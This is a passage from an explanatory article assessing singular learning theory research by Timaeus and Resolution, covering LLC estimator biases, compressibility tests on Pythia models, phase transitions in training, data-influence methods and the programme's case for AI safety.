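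Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and measured them throughout training. The table shows averages over the five networks for the usual estimate and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives subtract a different baseline loss, and the other two use the variance of the sampled loss.

| Epoch | Usual estimate | Baseline: lowest loss in the run | Baseline: lowest loss sampled around the final network | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, noise removed |
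|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

The usual estimate became positive only between epochs 8 and 9. In all five networks, it rose between epochs 40 and 100, while the two versions with other baselines fell. Since all three estimates use the same sampled losses, the choice of baseline alone determines whether the network seems to be getting more or less complex.

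A rising estimate early in training may therefore reflect a shrinking gradient rather than growing complexity. The gradient usually shrinks as training proceeds, and in Cai's linear case this alone raises the estimate towards zero. One way to check is to repeat the measurement at several localization strengths γ, because the error from the gradient changes with γ.

The variance columns come from a different estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019. In theory, t² times the variance of the sampled loss also approaches λ, and this method needs no baseline. But the variance also includes batch noise, so Cai evaluated the loss on many batches at each sampled point and subtracted the variation between batches. At epoch 40, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance estimate, and the share ranged from 88% with the tightest localization Cai tried to 63% with the loosest. These figures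 don't apply to the usual estimator, which averages the loss, so random errors in the samples mostly cancel.

Removing the noise from the variance revealed a late rise from 180 to 228. But the slope of the loss still biases the variance estimator. For a purely linear loss, it gives +t²h²‖g‖², the same error with the opposite sign. The late rise disappeared when Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss, so Cai doesn't interpret it as a change in curvature. All of these results come from one small type of network.

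### Rankings, trends and compressibility

The programme's researchers mostly defend LLC estimates as relative measures. If the same settings distort every estimate in the same way, comparisons between estimates can still be correct even if their absolute values are not. Lau and colleagues took this position on ResNet18, where they couldn't check absolute values. They trained the network with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, keeping the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, and say these were too rare to change the curves.

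Experiments on deep linear networks give this defence some support. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often pairs of estimates were in the same order as the true values, and the two adaptive samplers did well over a wider range of step sizes than the others. Some of the biases they found would also leave rankings intact on average. Plain SGLD gives estimates that are too low at the most degenerate solutions, where the true LLC is lowest, and RMSProp gives estimates that are too high at the less degenerate ones. Either error exaggerates the difference between the two without reversing it. Furman and Lau also tracked a modified estimate while a deep linear network learned patterns one at a time. The estimate rose at each step as the loss fell, although the loss curve already showed these steps.

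The defence fails when the distortion changes between the networks being compared. Cai's results suggest that this happens early in training, when the gradient is changing quickly. It is less of a concern late in training or on a plateau.

Urdshals and colleagues provide the main test on large models. They reasoned that a network with a low LLC has a large region of low loss around it, so it should tolerate having its weights rounded to a coarse grid. If a grid cell has to fit within the volume where the loss rises by less than ε, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

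(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters. They tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, the number of grid levels needed rose almost in a straight line with the LLC estimate, with an R² of at least 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit).

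This striking correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The fits cover only selected ranges of checkpoints. More importantly, both quantities rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of grid levels against the training step gives similar curves. Almost anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with compressibility in the same way. Some connection is also likely whether or not the estimates track the true LLC, because rounding and sampling both disturb the weights and measure how much the loss rises.

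Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC estimate kept rising. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave roughly the expected pattern, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight did not. Removing attention heads gave results too erratic to plot against the LLC.

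The sizes of the estimates also don't fit the theory. Urdshals and colleagues list "unrealistic values for large networks" as a serious problem with current practice, along with gaps in sampling theory and the unexplained effect of temperature. Their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. With an estimate of 300 for the smallest model, their formula gives about 0.00002 bits per weight, but even a choice between two values takes one bit. The formula leaves out constants, so it may explain why the two quantities rise together, but not the amounts.

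The sampler was also far from the minimum. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks had an average loss about 3.3 higher than the trained one. This is more than six times the increase the researchers allowed in the compression tests, but the LLC is defined by what happens as the increase shrinks to zero. The estimates may still measure something useful about these models' robustness on a coarse scale.

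A better test would compare models at the same training step, as Lau and colleagues did with ResNet18. If models trained with different learning rates or batch sizes had different LLC estimates, and those with lower estimates tolerated coarser grids, training time could not explain the correlation.

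## Are sharp transitions common, and does the work scale and help safety?

Timaeus's launch announcement in October 2023 included what the founders considered the strongest critique of developmental interpretability. Researchers knew that phase transitions exist in neural network training, but not how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. The founders expected this to be hard to find out because simple measurements might miss transitions.

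### S-curves without a phase transition

A reader of the announcement asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves are S-shaped, with a plateau, a quick drop and another plateau. But in physics, a phase transition involves a change in which state minimises some kind of energy, and the reader knew of no realistic network where anyone had shown this. The reader thought induction heads probably had a more ordinary explanation, which is that they need several components to work together, and improving one achieves little until the others are in place.

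A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to produce the effect. Suppose their product should equal 1 and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are near zero neither moves much. If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product p = ab follows

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

which is the equation of an S-curve. Starting from weights of 0.01, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.41. In the next 2.2 units the product reaches 0.9 and the loss drops to 0.005.

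Murfet replied that a phase transition was probably easier to establish than the reader thought. Bayesian transitions are phase transitions in the physicist's sense, and he argued that the same points of the loss landscape, where the gradient is zero, govern both these transitions and the drop during training. This was his reason for comparing LLC estimates before and after the drop and treating an increase as evidence of a Bayesian transition. He conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks, but thought one could be reasonably confident that they exist.

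The check he proposed is too easy to pass. The free energy formula gives a crossing for any two checkpoints if the loss falls and the LLC estimate rises from one to the other, however gradually. If the loss differs by 0.01 and the LLC by 10, the crossing is at about 9,100 examples. Another pair of checkpoints would give another crossing. To show that a real transition lies between two checkpoints, researchers would also have to show that the networks are in separate regions of the loss landscape, each near a point where the gradient is zero. Even accurate LLC estimates don't show this.

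The two-weight model also shows that an S-curve can occur without an underlying Bayesian transition. Suppose a Bayesian learner has a standard normal prior on each weight and receives n measurements of the product, with noise of variance 1. If the measurements average 1, the posterior peaks where the product is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 after two measurements, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. The peak moves gradually towards the solution. In the exchange, the reader had guessed that a Bayesian transition would be easy to prove for toy S-curves like this one, and the Timaeus side tentatively agreed. The guess is wrong for this model, though richer examples may behave differently. Murfet's condition doesn't apply to this model, because the plateau is at a saddle, where the LLC is undefined.

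Even where a Bayesian transition exists, it may not explain when the drop happens. Starting the two weights at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 more than doubles the length of the plateau, but the posterior doesn't depend on the starting weights.

### Stages in small transformers

The programme's researchers later studied two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text, and the other had about 50,000 and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers divided training into stages using the LLC estimate and other measurements. The language model's stages included learning how often pairs of neighbouring words occur and forming induction heads.

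The most interesting stages barely appear in the loss curve. Under the free energy formula, if two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has more probability. A learner might therefore simplify its solution while its loss stays flat. A member of the programme predicted such stages in mid-2023, and the team later found one in the language model and two in the regression model. The language model's stage covers the early part of induction head formation, when the heads that look back at the previous word begin to form. During this stage, the loss changes little and the LLC estimate falls. Then the rest of the circuit forms, the loss drops and the estimate rises. At the time, the team could not explain what was getting simpler in the early part.

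This is better evidence for the LLC than stepwise changes that are already visible in the loss. It is also fairly robust to the problem of measuring a network away from a minimum, because a shrinking gradient tends to raise the usual estimate and so would not produce a fall. A growing gradient could produce one.

It is less clear that these stages are sharp. A sceptic who looked at the language model results called the phases only roughly discrete, and thought that dependencies between components, where some can't form until others have, explained them at least as well as SLT did. The same sceptic estimated that every known transition of this kind takes more than about 5% of training, measured on a logarithmic scale of steps. In a run of 50,000 steps, a transition of that width starting at step 10,000 would end at about step 17,200 and take up 14% of the run, so "stage" describes it better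 than "jump". The programme's clearest examples of abrupt change remain the polygon model and the cheese-seeking agent, which are both toy systems.

### What a smooth loss curve hides

The overall loss of large language models usually falls smoothly during training, though particular abilities can appear abruptly. A smooth curve doesn't rule out transitions. If a model learned 1,000 skills, each suddenly, at times spread evenly over training, and each skill accounted for a thousandth of the total improvement, the loss would fall in what looked like a straight line. But this makes the hypothesis that models learn through sudden transitions hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the transitions are too small to see.

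The founders anticipated this difficulty in their original agenda. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) listed ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too rare to account for most of a network's structure, or so frequent that researchers couldn't identify the important ones. A single transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to interpret the whole model again each time. The structures formed in transitions might also not fit together into an account of the final network.

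They responded to the worry about size by citing evidence that networks can learn well when training is confined to a small number of directions in parameter space. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a single direction can change every weight at once, so training in a few directions can still change many components. The success of pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights with little loss of performance, is more relevant because it concerns the weights themselves.

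Another reader of the launch announcement expected a transition detector to be "firing all the time". The team answered that transitions probably come in a range of sizes and that the large ones, such as the onset of induction heads, would be easiest to find. They also said this could go wrong if a few transitions were large enough for anyone to see without new theory, but everything relevant to alignment happened in much smaller ones, with a wide gap in between, that were too small to study with reasonable resources.

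To study smaller structures, the researchers measured the LLC of a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. In a small language model, heads with low values at the end of training carried out simple rules, such as matching brackets, while heads with high values had memorised common word sequences. The more sequences a head had memorised, the higher its value tended to be. Many components' values rose and later fell during training, and the researchers suggested that further training should have less effect on a component after its value falls. An experiment could test this by retraining the network before and after the fall and comparing how much each head changes.

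### From transitions to the effects of data

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that the founders had understated the importance of transitions. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so observers have time to see where its behaviour is heading. During a transition their extrapolations fail, which makes transitions the most important moments to detect. Members of the programme have made a similar argument, while accepting that some dangerous capabilities may develop gradually. But the argument assumes that slow changes are easy to notice. Behavioural tests could all miss a gradual change in how a network pursues its goals until the network is in a new situation.

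Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, made the opposite criticism in a review of the agenda. She called it one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that transitions should be its central object. She thought SLT might explain generalisation whether or not transitions matter, and that generalisation was important enough to be the focus instead. She also wanted the theory to replace exact Bayesian learning with something a computer can carry out, perhaps a sampler whose running time depends on some feature of the geometry. Finally, she wanted it to explain what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general.

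The programme has since moved partly in her direction. By 2025 its researchers still put development at the center of their plans for safety, but they said their tools had uses beyond studying development. They had focused on development early on partly because the LLC of a finished network is a single number, whereas tracking it through training gives a curve. Newer measurements give more information about a single network, so researchers don't always need the training history.

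The main one is the susceptibility, a component's response to a small change in the data. Suppose that a change of size h turns the loss from L into L + hΔ. The average of any measured quantity φ over the sampled networks then changes at the rate

−nβ × Cov(φ, Δ)

where Cov is the covariance across those networks. If the networks with high φ tend to do badly on the added data, adding that data lowers φ. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a data change without retraining. If φ is the loss on one example and Δ is the loss on another, the same formula estimates how training on the second affects performance on the first. The programme calls this a Bayesian influence function and uses it to trace behaviour back to training data.

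Wang and Murfet's *Patterning: The Dual of Interpretability* (January 2026) proposed the reverse problem of choosing training data to produce a desired structure. As a made-up example, suppose that 1% more code in the training data strengthens circuit A by 2 units and circuit B by 1, while 1% more fiction strengthens both by 1. To strengthen A by 1 unit and leave B unchanged, the designer adds 1% more code and removes 1% of the fiction.

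The calculation becomes fragile when different kinds of data have similar effects. If fiction strengthened A by 1.9 units instead of 1, the designer would need 10% more code and 10% less fiction, a change that may be too large for the formula to hold. A measurement error of about 5% in the 1.9 would also leave no usable answer. And the covariance describes networks close to the one already trained, whereas training a new network on different data could produce a very different one. The obvious test is to retrain on the chosen data. Success would be stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers would have made the change themselves.

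### How far the methods scale

In early 2024, Timaeus said one of its main uncertainties was whether researchers could estimate SLT's central quantities at sufficient scale. Researchers can now run the estimator on models with billions of parameters, but what they can check depends on the type and size of the network.

| Network | Parameters | What researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon model | 18 | The posterior jumps near the predicted amount of data |
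| Small language model | About 3 million | Changes in the LLC estimate accompany the formation of known structures |
| Deep linear networks | Up to about 100 million | LLC estimates are close to known values |
| Pythia language models | Up to 6.9 billion | LLC estimates rise together with the precision the weights need |

Only the smallest network provides direct evidence of a Bayesian transition. Lakkapragada (2025), an outside researcher, also studied the free energy in toy settings in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. At 6.9 billion parameters, the evidence is a correlation that training time could explain.

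Resolution has described Timaeus's agenda as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory to "practical applications at billion-parameter scale". Its announcement doesn't name the applications. The Pythia experiments reach that scale, and compressing a model is a practical use, but the researchers didn't need the LLC to do it, and the result doesn't concern alignment. Timaeus has also published models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Their names indicate that they are Pythia networks of 410 million and 1 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning. The uploads show that the team trains models of this size, but not what it learned from them.

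Measuring parts of a network separately could require too much computation. At 200 sampling steps per measurement, tracking 1,000 attention heads over 100 checkpoints would take 20 million steps. Researchers could reduce this by sampling several parts together or measuring only selected checkpoints, but they would then need another way to decide where to look. Resolution plans to spend its new grant on small and medium-scale experiments and has ruled out large training runs, so testing its methods during the training of a leading model would require a company's cooperation.

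### The safety case and its critics

A sceptic of SLT told the programme's researchers in a forum discussion that none of its proposed uses seemed both plausible and considerably useful. The sceptic argued that anyone who wanted to know when the 3-million-parameter model acquired an ability could test it at each checkpoint. The sceptic also expected the behaviours that matter most for safety to be spread across much of the network, and thought these behaviours might form through a huge number of tiny transitions that blur together, or through no transition at all.

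One of the programme's mathematicians replied that behavioural tests leave the main problem unsolved, because many different networks can reach the same low loss and the same good safety scores, then behave differently in new situations. SLT addresses this problem directly because the posterior gives more weight to networks with a low LLC. The early experiments served to validate the measurement, so the team chose cases where other methods could confirm the answer. The mathematician accepted that the work had not yet produced practical benefits.

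The reply gives a good reason to want a theory of generalisation, but not yet to rely on this one, because no theorem identifies which behaviours have a low LLC. The sceptic said that notably better predictions of model behaviour, even in a limited set of cases, would be persuasive. Safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, would be a natural trial. Researchers could take models that pass the same tests, predict from internal measurements which will fail on new requests, and compare these predictions with those from ordinary behavioural testing.

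Early warning is harder than detection. A reader of Hoogland and colleagues' work asked whether the methods could find the conditions for a transition before it happens, since an algorithm might be forming in a network long before it affects performance. Murfet answered that performance lags behind the underlying change and that the LLC seemed to respond earlier, at least in the polygon model. He did not know whether it responded early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form, but he guessed that the transition itself would contain the information needed to understand it. If so, detecting the transition would be enough to direct an investigation, but developers would need an earlier warning to stop a dangerous capability from forming.

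By 2026 the founders described a narrower role for the theory. In the launch announcement for Resolution, they and their new colleagues wrote that SLT might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence behaviour) but not the settings (what the behaviour should be), which they expect scalable oversight to help with. The announcement also acknowledged that no existing alignment theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. By that account, Timaeus's results had not changed how companies align their most capable systems.

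In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland defended long-term theoretical work by comparing AI to the steam engine. He described how high-pressure engines caused disasters but were too valuable to give up, and how thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases later explained what was happening inside them. The comparison supports the idea that theory can catch up with engineering, but by his account this took two to five decades, and Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. They hope AI systems will speed up the theory enough, but say they are not confident that this will work in time.

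The history of steam also illustrates the worry that this research could make AI more powerful. Hoogland noted that the early gas laws led engineers towards higher temperatures and pressures, which made engines more efficient. Similarly, a method for choosing data to produce a wanted structure would work for useful abilities as well as for safe behaviour. Timaeus acknowledged this risk at its launch. It said that it did not publish by default and would decide project by project, though it judged that its projects at the time posed no significant risk. Resolution has reversed that default and intends to publish openly and quickly, after reviewing work for possible misuse.
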